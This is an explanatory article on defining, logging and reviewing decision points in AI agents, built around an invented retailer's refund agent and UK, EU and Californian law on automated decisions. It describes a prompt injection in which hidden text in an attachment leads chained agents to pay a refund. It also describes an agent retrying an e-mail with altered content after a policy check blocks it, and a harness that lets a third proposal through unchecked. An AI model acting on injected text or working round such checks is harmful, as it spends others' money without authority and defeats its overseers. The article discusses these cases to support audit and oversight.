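# Decision points in AI agents: how to define them, what to log and when a person must review

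## What is a decision point in an AI agent, and why map them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and acts through tools, for example by querying a database, making a payment or sending an e-mail. Companies give agents tasks such as answering complaints, changing software or analysing data. An agent completes such a task in many steps, and the software does not mark any one of them as "the decision". A decision point is a place in the agent's work that the organisation has defined as a decision, with its own record and rules. Decision-boundary mapping means choosing those places, specifying what the system stores at each, and deciding which of them must wait for a person. The result is a decision map, which lists each decision point with its owner, record and rule for human review.

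### How an agent works

An agent runs on a loop. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. Ordinary code around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding code carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. The agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user.

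Engineers call the code around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of it. The model only produces text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out the actions, so that is where an organisation can record, hold back or refuse them.

A run is everything an agent does on one task, from instruction to finish. A step is one event in a run: a model call, a tool call or a handover to another agent. The path is the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far in the run. The log is where the harness and the tools record each event as it happens.

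### A refund agent

Consider a retailer whose agent handles complaints about orders. The retailer is invented, and so are all its numbers. In one run the agent does the following:

1. It reads a customer's complaint.
2. It looks up the order and the customer's account.
3. It gets a fraud score of 0.81 from an outside service.
4. It writes a plan for the case.
5. It refunds $450.
6. It restricts the customer's pay-later credit, which is the permission to buy now and pay in instalments.
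7. It e-mails the customer.

The agent makes 2,000 runs a day, of which 40 include step 6.

A real log of even this short run would have more than seven entries, because each tool call follows a model call that proposed it. How step 4 is classified also depends on the agent. In many agents, a plan is just text the model writes before its next tool call, but Codex gives the model a separate tool for updating its plan, so planning appears as a tool call.

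In machine learning, "decision boundary" has an older meaning, which applies to the fraud score. It is the line, or in many dimensions the surface, that separates a classifier's categories. If the retailer treats every score above 0.80 as suspicious, an order at 0.81 falls just on the suspicious side. That boundary belongs to one model and its data, whereas the boundaries in decision-boundary mapping run through a workflow and separate the steps that count as decisions from those that do not. Both meanings are in use, sometimes in the same text. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) refers to the boundary that a model learns, and also uses "decision boundary" for the part of a decision record that lists the earlier decisions a decision relied on and the systems that use its result.

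The closest published approach to decision-boundary mapping is "decision surface mapping", which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends in *Project Zero for AI Governance*. A company using it looks for the places where AI decides instead of listing the AI products it owns. The firm's example is similar to the refund agent. One assistant drafts replies to customers, a separate model picks out the high-priority customers, and a script pushes refunds into the billing system. No inventory would list the three as one AI system, yet together they determine who gets money and when. The firm's advice is based on its lawyers' observations in the field, not on measurement. Its map covers a whole enterprise, while decision-boundary mapping looks for the places where AI decides within a single run.

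### Why logs leave the decision unsettled

Most agents already produce many records. According to *LEDGER* (2026), observability systems, which engineers use to monitor running software, expose prompts, tool calls, model responses, intermediate outputs and errors. For step 6 of the refund run, such a system would record the name of the account tool, the customer's number, the new credit status, a time and the word "success".

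The customer writes in to ask who cut off their credit, and why. Several answers fit that entry equally well. The fraud service may have made the decision in effect, because nobody would have restricted the account without its score of 0.81. The model may have made it at step 4, when it wrote the restriction into the plan, and step 6 only carried it out. Or a manager may have made it months earlier by writing an instruction to restrict credit above a certain score. An engineer can't determine which answer is right even from the full log, because the retailer never said which of these it treats as the decision.

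Solozobov uses the term decision diffusion for the general problem that an outcome emerges from a chain of smaller choices, with no single point where the decision can be recorded. The paper relies on analysis rather than an experiment, and its strongest claims concern systems in which several agents delegate work to one another. A single refund agent is a milder case, but the paper's distinction between two kinds of evidence applies to it in full. A log of executed actions shows what happened, but accountability also requires evidence of why someone or something had the authority to act. In an agent, that rationale is largely in prompts and reasoning that the system discards when the task ends.

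Bolin's account of Codex shows how this happens. When a conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items so that the model can continue. The harness receives the model's reasoning as a brief summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Both arrangements have good engineering reasons, but they mean that a company cannot rely on the agent's working memory as a record of its reasons.

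Readable reasoning would help, though less than one might expect. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which deals with scientific agents, points out that nobody can independently judge a choice inside a reasoning trace before identifying the alternatives and the criterion. The refund agent's plan might read "refund in full, restrict pay-later", which is clear but leaves out what an auditor would want to know: whether the agent could have paid the refund and left the credit alone, or passed the case to an employee, and what would have decided the choice.

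Some logs also omit steps that would change how an auditor reads the rest. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an e-mail. The log shows both actions, but not that the agent first tried to send a different e-mail, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. From the log alone, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary e-mail from an attempt to get around the rules. The example is hypothetical, but real designs can produce the same gap. In the agent loop of *Think Before You Act* (2026), a check examines each proposed write action before the harness carries it out. If the check flags a proposal, the harness discards it without executing or storing it, and the model tries again with temporary feedback. After two such revisions, the next proposal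 goes through unchecked. This keeps the agent's history short and prevents endless retries. But unless the harness keeps a separate log of rejected proposals, the refund agent's history could omit two rejected refunds of $900 and show only an unchecked payment of $450.

How much a log entry reveals also depends on the agent's tools. Anthropic notes that a general command tool gives the harness only a string of text, with "the same shape for every action". A lookup and a refund therefore look alike until someone interprets the command. A dedicated refund tool has typed fields for the order and the amount, which the harness can check, block or store. A log entry can reveal even less when the model writes code that makes several tool calls in a row, which Anthropic recommends for speed and cost. Only the code's final output returns to the model, so a single entry in the harness's log could cover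 the lookup, the refund and the credit restriction together.

Even a log built to record decisions may not match what happened. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a policy decision point, a service that checks a proposed action against the organisation's rules and then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. In Shaw's opening example, the service allows a $450 refund and the agent pays it, but a database crash then erases the last few seconds of records, leaving no record that the payment was authorised. Conversely, in tests with injected faults, 4,548 recorded decisions reached the calling software after its two-second deadline had passed. A recorded "allow" is therefore evidence that the service permitted an action, but the retailer needs separate evidence that the money moved.

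Logging more events is not enough by itself, and Nian and colleagues give a short proof of why. If a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains that field, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, a retailer may require an employee's approval before any credit restriction. If its log has no field for the approver's identity, ten thousand more entries about database queries will not show whether anyone approved step 6. Somebody has to choose the fields before the run, and to do that they must know which steps they will later have to defend.

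### What a decision map settles

An organisation's decision map specifies what counts as a decision, what the system records at each one, and who must review it.

The first is mostly a matter of judgement, although software can propose candidates. *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026) uses a language model to extract decision points from the written procedures that an agent follows. It does this in three independent passes and merges the results. It then sorts the decision points by how the agent can resolve them. Some are fixed checks that code can answer, such as whether an order is less than 30 days old. Others are judgements over a limited set of options, such as whether a complaint concerns damage, delay or something else. The rest call for open-ended writing, like the e-mail at step 7. Such a list gives the retailer a useful start, but it doesn't rank decision points by their consequences.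 Restricting credit above a fixed score would be listed as a fixed check, though it may be the step that matters most to the customer. Some laws also have their own definitions of a decision, which apply regardless of what the retailer would prefer to count.

What the record should contain depends largely on who will read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends different views of the same actions. Developers can have the detailed sequence of steps and errors, while auditors need the versions of the policy, model and harness, along with any overrides. The person affected should see only the action that concerns them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. The retailer's customer is asking for this last view, which an engineering log isn't designed to provide.

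The map can also specify who must review a decision and when. An entry for step 6 could name the head of consumer credit as owner, require the record to include the fraud score and the rule applied to it, and require the agent to wait for an employee's approval. An entry for step 5 might let refunds below a set amount go ahead and have an employee review a sample afterwards.

A map can hide decisions if its units are too large. Suppose the retailer treats the whole run as one decision, "complaint handled". The record for the customer's case then looks like a success, because it shows that a complaint came in and the retailer paid out $450. It doesn't show the credit restriction, and an employee who opens runs at random will find a restriction in only about one of every fifty.

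Suppose instead that the retailer treats every step as a decision. Its employees would then face about 12,000 records a day, nearly all of them lookups, scores and routine e-mails. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) identify this as a central difficulty with long tasks, because the volume of activity and the scattered evidence make it hard to see which choices a person should check. They built a benchmark from software projects and real coding sessions, and had eight language models look for such choices. In most settings, the models did better with evidence grouped into related behaviours than with the original material. Because the tests used models, the result does not show that people would benefit as much, but it suggests that the most detailed record is not necessarily the most useful.

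Very small units have another defect that more reading time would not fix. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) defines an agent's action as any discrete step, but argues that the unit of harm is a sequence. An employee who sees only step 5 finds an ordinary refund for a plausible complaint, and one who sees only step 6 finds a restriction based on a high fraud score. Only someone who sees both steps can notice that the agent accepted the customer's complaint as genuine and then treated the same customer as a likely fraudster.

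## What does the law count as a decision, and what must be logged?

A retailer is largely free to draw its decision map as it likes, but data protection law treats some outcomes of a run as decisions, whatever the map calls them. The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

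The GDPR doesn't define "decision", so regulators and courts have had to work out what it covers. If the retailer has customers in Britain, the EU and California, what counts as a decision by its refund agent differs somewhat in each place. The EU's separate law on AI adds a duty to log events, whether or not they are decisions.

### The UK regulator's draft definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime that relies on safeguards. A British retailer can therefore let software make significant decisions about customers in most cases, as long as the customers can challenge the result. Stricter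 conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The retailer also can't justify the decision by a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that UK law approves in advance. Preventing crime is one of these purposes, so the restriction matters for fraud work.

On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the new articles. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. The rules on automated decisions apply only if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

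Taken alone, the definition of a decision covers much of the refund run. The fraud score at step 3 is a conclusion the service reaches by analysis, and it influences what the agent does next. The same is true of the plan at step 4. The law narrows its scope mainly through its requirements about significance and human involvement.

Under the draft, a system that only applies a rule a person has already set does not make a decision of its own. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the rest. It contrasts this with a lettings platform whose system analyses a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease. That result is a decision because it depends on an assessment of the person.

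The refund agent can have rules of both sorts. If it refuses refunds on orders more than 30 days old, it applies a limit that a manager chose, without assessing the customer. The credit restriction is harder to classify. If the agent follows a manager's standing instruction to restrict credit above a score of 0.80, it relies on an evaluation of the particular customer, although the retailer might argue that this is a human rule too.

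A companion page, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), gives a similar example. An insurer's system infers from drivers' social media posts how safely they drive, converts this into a risk score and bases the premium on it. The ICO treats basing the premium on the score as automated decision-making. The draft guidance also says that designing a system doesn't count as human involvement in what the system later decides. Neither passage directly addresses a fixed threshold, so a lawyer could still argue that a system makes no decision when it applies one. The safer reading is that the system makes a decision at step 6. There is little room to dispute that reading if the model weighs the score against the complaint and the order history before it restricts the credit.

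The restriction could be significant for some customers. The ICO says that freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud can be significant, and it tells organisations to consider effects on creditworthiness and access to financial services. It thinks film recommendations usually don't have a significant effect. Losing pay-later credit at one shop is milder than losing access to a bank account, but it could matter a great deal to a customer whose washing machine has broken and who can't pay for a new one at once. Under the draft, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can separate the people who will feel a significant effect from those who won't. The retailer would therefore apply them to all 40 restrictions a day.

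The last part of the test is whether there is meaningful human involvement, which roughly means that a trained person with authority to change the outcome considers the case before the decision takes effect. Nobody does this at step 6. In an ICO example, a bank's profiling system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO counts this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. The retailer's restriction is similar, so it probably meets all three parts of the test. Where a person does take part, the organisation should record how, according to the draft.

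The three parts also interact. The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can more easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. For instance, the retailer might have an employee approve every refund above $400. If it treats the refund as "the decision" in the run, it will conclude that a person was involved. The employee may have reviewed the $450 refund carefully, but nobody considered the credit restriction that followed a moment later.

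The guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still refers to the guidance as "forthcoming". The retailer can use the draft as a good indication of how the regulator reads the law, but the wording may change.

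### When a score is itself the decision

The most important EU ruling on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023, case C-634/21). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan, and sends these scores to lenders. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

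SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much weight each had, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing such a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

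The Court held that it could, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Taking the conditions in Article 22 in turn, the Court found that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The automation was not in dispute, because SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of personal traits. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court concluded from this that the score itself significantly affects the person, even though it is the bank that refuses the loan.

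The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA's scoring would be mere preparation and Article 22 would not cover it. OQ could then not demand from SCHUFA the information that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions, including meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank might owe her that information, but it generally wouldn't have it.

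In the refund run, the outside fraud service is in roughly the same position as SCHUFA. Whether its score of 0.81 is a decision in its own right depends on how the retailer's agent uses such scores. If 42 customers a day score above 0.80 and the agent restricts 40 of them, the score looks decisive. If 400 customers score above 0.80 and the agent restricts 40 after examining their order histories, the score looks more like one piece of evidence among several. The Court set no percentage, so a lawyer could argue either way in many cases between these two.

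To find out how strongly its agent draws on the score, the retailer therefore has to log the score in every run, including those that end without a restriction. If it logged only the runs that end in a restriction, nearly every one would show a high score, and the retailer would learn little about how often a high score leads to no restriction. Comparing the two kinds of run still isn't conclusive, since the agent might have reached the same result from the order history without the score. But the comparison is the nearest equivalent to the evidence that was decisive in the SCHUFA ruling.

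A fraud score also differs from a credit score. The Court ruled on a prediction of someone's ability to meet payment commitments and did not decide how Article 22 applies to fraud detection. Its reasoning about the breadth of "decision" and the gap in protection applies fairly naturally to the outside fraud service, but the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something national law may authorise.

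If the score at step 3 counts as a decision, the restriction at step 6 still counts too, because it takes away the customer's credit and nobody reviews it. One run could then contain two decisions, with the fraud service responsible for the score and the retailer responsible for the restriction. The retailer's decision map needs an entry for each. Its contract with the fraud service should also secure enough information about the scoring to answer the customer, so that the retailer doesn't end up in the bank's position.

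The UK draft appears to treat scores differently. In the insurer example, the ICO calls the risk score profiling and the premium the automated decision. It draws the same distinction for a hospital whose system predicts patients' risk levels and then triages them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because in each example one organisation both produces the score and acts on it. The gap that concerned the Court of Justice arises when three parties are involved. A retailer with its own fraud model would hold all the information, so the customer would lose much less if the score were treated as preparation. Still, UK courts may consider EU judgments made after Brexit but are not bound by them, and the UK might settle the three-party case differently.

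### Employers that overlooked their own decisions

Some evidence suggests that organisations fail to notice decisions that the law would recognise. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use automation in hiring. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers with automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions as part of this process". Chambers takes the report to mean that employers don't realise they are making such decisions. *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the regulator found serious deficiencies in safeguards, risk assessments and transparency.

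The finding doesn't show how common the mistake is, because the employers volunteered to talk to the regulator and were too few to represent employers in general. The words "many" and "likely" also leave individual cases in doubt. But the finding is fairly strong evidence that employers do make the mistake, since a regulator with expertise in the law looked at actual hiring processes.

An employer can make this mistake sincerely, because people usually run the last stages of hiring, where they interview candidates and choose among them. It can believe that people make its hiring decisions while a filter at the first stage rejects some applicants on its own, without anyone looking at them. The same can happen with the refund agent. A manager who handles every complaint the agent passes on might say, correctly, that people deal with those difficult cases, while 40 other customers a day lose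 their credit with no one involved.

### What the EU AI Act requires in a log

The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so the retailer needs some record of how its agent restricted a customer's credit, but the law doesn't prescribe a format. The EU's AI Act is more explicit, as Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

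The article ties those events to three purposes. The log must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. It must help the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, monitor the system after sale. It must also let the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

Article 12 doesn't define "event" or mention decisions. It lists required fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places. These systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider must decide which events and fields serve the article's purposes. If the refund agent were high-risk, a log with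 one entry per tool call would clearly record events. Someone could object that this log doesn't provide enough traceability for an agent that affects people's credit, but they would have to argue from the article's general purposes, because it lists no required events or fields for such an agent.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law can limit this period, because it forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

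Six months is short compared with the time a dispute can take. OQ complained to the Hesse authority in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the judgment came in December 2023. A company that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum would have had none left to examine by the time the authority ruled. Article 26 also limits deployers' duty to logs "under their control". The retailer may hold the harness's log, while the company that hosts the model and the fraud service hold theirs, and Article 26 does not oblige the retailer to obtain either.

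These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

Many agents will fall outside these duties even after they begin. The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, access to public benefits, law enforcement and evaluating people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes software, books travel or answers complaints is not high-risk merely because it is autonomous or makes hundreds of tool calls. A system with a listed use is still exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. Systems on the market before the duties begin are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

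The refund agent is a borderline case. The list doesn't include handling complaints. It does include evaluating creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. If the agent restricts pay-later credit because the customer may be unable to repay, the logging duties probably apply, but if it does so because of suspected fraud, they probably don't. The account tool would log the same entry in both cases, so the retailer needs to record the reason for the restriction, if only to know what else it must record.

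A company can also bring an agent under these duties by changing what the agent is used for. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the retailer edited its complaints agent's prompt to make it assess customers' ability to repay, the retailer could take on the provider's obligations, including the logging obligation in Article 12.

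The AI Act does refer to decisions in Article 86, which gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An organisation could therefore comply with Article 12 by logging events and still be unable to give a good explanation under Article 86, because none of the logged events includes the reasons for the decision.

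The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, is meant to give developers more detail than Article 12 does. Its draft describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a shared structure for the contents of a log, called an information model. Organisations are to use it together with a risk management process. ISO and IEC circulated the draft in 2025, and European standards bodies have been working on adopting it. Following the standard is voluntary. A European version would create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only after the EU had published a reference to it in its Official Journal. The standard also covers events rather than decisions, so it can help the retailer log the credit restriction consistently, but it doesn't settle whether the restriction, the plan or the score was the decision.

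### California's closed list

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate automated decisions. California's privacy agency has adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", defined as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules took effect at the start of 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. They must notify people before using it, let them opt out in many cases and, on request, explain its logic and the outcome.

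The rules define a significant decision as one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Financial and lending services expressly include credit and instalment payment plans, so pay-later credit falls within this definition, and the retailer doesn't have to ask how badly a particular customer needs it. Restricting existing credit seems to count as denying it, though this is open to some argument. A larger doubt is which law applies, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, and the retailer's credit records might fall under that exemption.

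A closed list is easier to turn into a decision map than a test of effects is. A developer could mark every tool that grants, limits or withdraws credit as a decision point without knowing anything about the customer. But the list misses some decisions. If the agent could also ban a customer from the shop's website, the ban would fall outside California's list, which doesn't include general retail. Under the UK draft, the retailer would have to consider how far the ban affected the customer's choices, reputation and access to essential services, and might find that it affected some customers significantly.

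The fraud score also has a different status under the Californian definition. A significant decision is one that results in the customer getting or losing a service, which points to step 6. The score is part of the technology that the retailer uses to reach that decision. The definition has no counterpart to the SCHUFA ruling that an outside company's score can be a decision by that company.

### What organisations still have to define

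The UK regulator has said that it needs more evidence on how the rules work for agents, and on 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence that ran until 20 November. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests in it. One is about how logging supports compliant decisions that take place over several stages. Another is about structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, with records that reveal tampering. A third is about summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. The document creates no binding duties, but the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator takes into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

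The retailer can't wait for that code before it decides what to log. In its report on advertising, the ICO says that organisations stay responsible for processing personal information when they hand activities to an agent, and that agents don't create new data protection requirements in that field. The existing rules therefore apply to the refund agent now, though nobody has yet said exactly how to apply them to a multi-step run.

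Much of what remains unclear is how the steps relate to each other. Restricting someone's credit is probably a decision under the law, but it is unclear whether the plan at step 4 and the restriction at step 6 are one decision or two. This affects where an employee would have to intervene and which entry should hold the reasons. It is also unclear whether the refund and the restriction are part of the same decision. The retailer also has to choose how much reliance on the fraud score it will treat as strong, and which fields will show whether a restriction was about fraud or ability to repay.

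Some decisions fall outside these definitions, which depend on effects on a person. If the agent pays $450 to a fraudster, the retailer loses money, but the recipient has suffered no significant harm that data protection law would recognise. A coding agent that deletes a company's database may not affect any identifiable person in a way that these laws cover. Companies would still want both actions on their decision maps, and they have to find their own grounds for including them.

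## Which steps of an agent's run should count as decisions?

The retailer has to choose its own criteria for steps that no law defines as decisions. It helps to start by separating three events that an ordinary log often merges: the model produces text, the agent adopts that text as its next step, and a tool changes something.

### Output, decision and action

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the phrase "process the refund" to distinguish information, decisions and actions. The phrase is only information when a language model writes it. It becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it as the next step of a plan, and an action when the agent calls a tool with credentials that can move money. Each event needs its own control, because a filter on the model's text does not establish whether the agent has authority to pay.

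In their example, three agents handle citizens' complaints at a government office. One complaint has a scanned attachment with hidden text that the model can read but people can't see. The text says that the matter is settled and tells the reader to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees and close the file. The first agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The second reads the summary, drafts a closure and asks the third, which has a refund tool, to pay. No component has malfunctioned, and no person has decided that the citizen should get the money. The hidden text was information until the second agent acted on it. If the office recorded only the payment, its log would show an authorised agent making a refund within its limit.

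Many agents have no separate planning component. In a simple agent loop, the model names a tool and the harness runs it at once, so nothing records the adoption. Darapaneni and colleagues say that such a system has no governance at all. This seems too strong for an agent that can only read public web pages, but it is fair for one with a refund tool. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, adds an authorisation check between the model's proposal and its execution. Authorisation isn't quite the same as adoption, since an agent can adopt a step that the control layer then refuses. For the refund agent, the retailer can treat a plan or tool call as adopted when the harness accepts it.

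When something goes wrong, some of the three events can happen without the others. Suppose the agent plans to refund $450 and restrict the customer's credit, but the account tool is offline and the run ends after the refund. A log of actions would not include the restriction, even though the agent had concluded that the customer's credit should be restricted. If another run reads the unfinished plan a week later, it may apply the restriction.

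Or suppose the payment service doesn't respond, so the harness sends the refund request two more times. That is one decision and three attempts, and the customer may have received anything from nothing to $1,350. Engineers usually handle this with an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Shaw's policy decision point stores an "operation id" with each decision to match the request with its record. *Beyond the Black Box* (Thatikonda, 2026), an article for practitioners, recommends an "idempotency key", which lets the service carrying out the action detect a repeat.

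*Faramesh* derives an action's identifier from its content. In a test with a million duplicate requests from 64 concurrent processes, no action ran twice. But if a customer returns two identical $450 chairs from one order, the second refund could look like a repeat of the first. The retailer can avoid this by creating the identifier when the agent adopts the step, so that each decision has one identifier no matter how many attempts follow.

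A decision can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Darapaneni and colleagues warn about agents that check a permission at step one and act on it at step five without checking again. If the refund agent makes its plan at 10:00 and pays at 10:20, an employee may have refunded the same order by phone in between. An auditor can see this only if the record has a separate time for each event.

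### Four tests for picking out decisions

The easiest test to apply is whether a step changes something outside the agent, for example by writing to a database, making a payment or sending a message. Knowing which tool the step uses is usually enough to tell. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or modify something. Tools that modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and couldn't observe whether agents called the tools.

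In the refund run, this test catches the refund, the credit restriction and the e-mail. It misses steps that can do harm by reading data without changing anything. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls, and one of the riskier groups consisted of calls that retrieve and display patients' medical records.

The test also misses refusals, because an agent that turns down a complaint may stop without calling a tool. *Right-to-Act* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking decisions before execution, treats not acting as a valid outcome, for instance when the system defers a case or returns it for more information. The retailer can do something similar by requiring the agent to close every case with a tool that takes an outcome and a reason, so that a refusal also produces an event.

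A narrower test is whether anyone can undo the step. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn this into a score between 0 and 1. For each tool, a person writes down how its effect could be reversed and gives a weight *w* for their confidence in that judgement. The score then depends on the kind of reversal:

- If another tool exactly undoes the effect, the score is *w*.
- If the undo works only under a condition, the score is *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
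- If a later action can only compensate at some loss, the score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the tool uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step. In the experiments, the system blocked anything below 0.80.

With invented weights, the refund agent's credit restriction might score 0.95, because one call to the account tool lifts it. The refund might score 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, because the retailer could try to recover the money but would lose some in fees and disputes. The e-mail scores 0. The test therefore flags the refund and the e-mail but not the restriction, which may matter most to the customer. Lifting the restriction a week later would restore the database entry, but the customer would still have gone a week without a washing machine.

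Kang and colleagues say their score measures whether a step is recoverable, not whether it is safe or authorised. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Blocking low-scoring calls raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, but in retail it lowered the score for five of the six models. A likely reason is that retail customers often ask for things that are hard to undo, so the system blocked what they wanted. Because the experiment tested blocking, it provides little evidence on whether irreversibility is a good reason to keep a record. If irreversibility were the only test, though, almost no steps would count as decisions. Anthropic found that just 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample from late 2025 and early 2026 appeared irreversible, though its own model classified them, looking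 at each call in isolation.

Another test is whether the agent had a real choice. Under this test, the plan at step 4 is a decision because the agent could have left the customer's credit unchanged. The test misses outcomes that follow from a fixed rule, such as restricting credit whenever the fraud score exceeds 0.80, even though the customer still loses their credit.

Taken literally, the choice test also counts far too many steps as decisions, because the model chooses every step of a run, even whether to look up the order before the account. It makes sense to count only choices whose alternatives would lead to different results for the customer or the company. The retailer can look for these by having the agent write the plan several times from the same evidence for each of fifty old cases. If the restriction appears in some plans for a case and not in others, the agent is exercising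 discretion. Consistent plans don't rule out discretion, since an agent may make the same judgement every time.

The last test is whether the step affects a person's rights, which is roughly the test in data protection law. It covers the credit restriction and can cover refusals and intrusive reading that the other tests miss. It doesn't cover actions that harm only the company, such as a faulty software fix that takes the retailer's shop offline for a day.

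No step in the refund run clearly passes all four tests. The restriction is reversible, and the refund and the e-mail take nothing away from the customer. But if passing any one test were enough, the map would include every routine e-mail. The tests work better for finding candidates, which the retailer then has to choose from.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) suggests a basis for that selection. It distinguishes institutional decisions from other AI tasks because they have lasting effects, they must be explained, the authority to make them depends on someone's role, and accountability for them outlasts the session. For the retailer, the test is whether anyone might reasonably ask, months later, who authorised the step and why. Someone might well ask that about a refund or a refusal, but is unlikely to ask it about the e-mail that announced it.

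### Steps that shape a later decision

Some steps change nothing but still largely determine what happens next. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the output of an early step becomes part of the context for later ones. At step 2, the refund agent might retrieve only the past year's orders and miss eight years of reliable payment. It might summarise the account as "three earlier claims for missing parcels" and leave out that the courier admitted losing all three. A model that reads this summary is more likely to restrict the customer's credit, and the restriction will look justified in the record.

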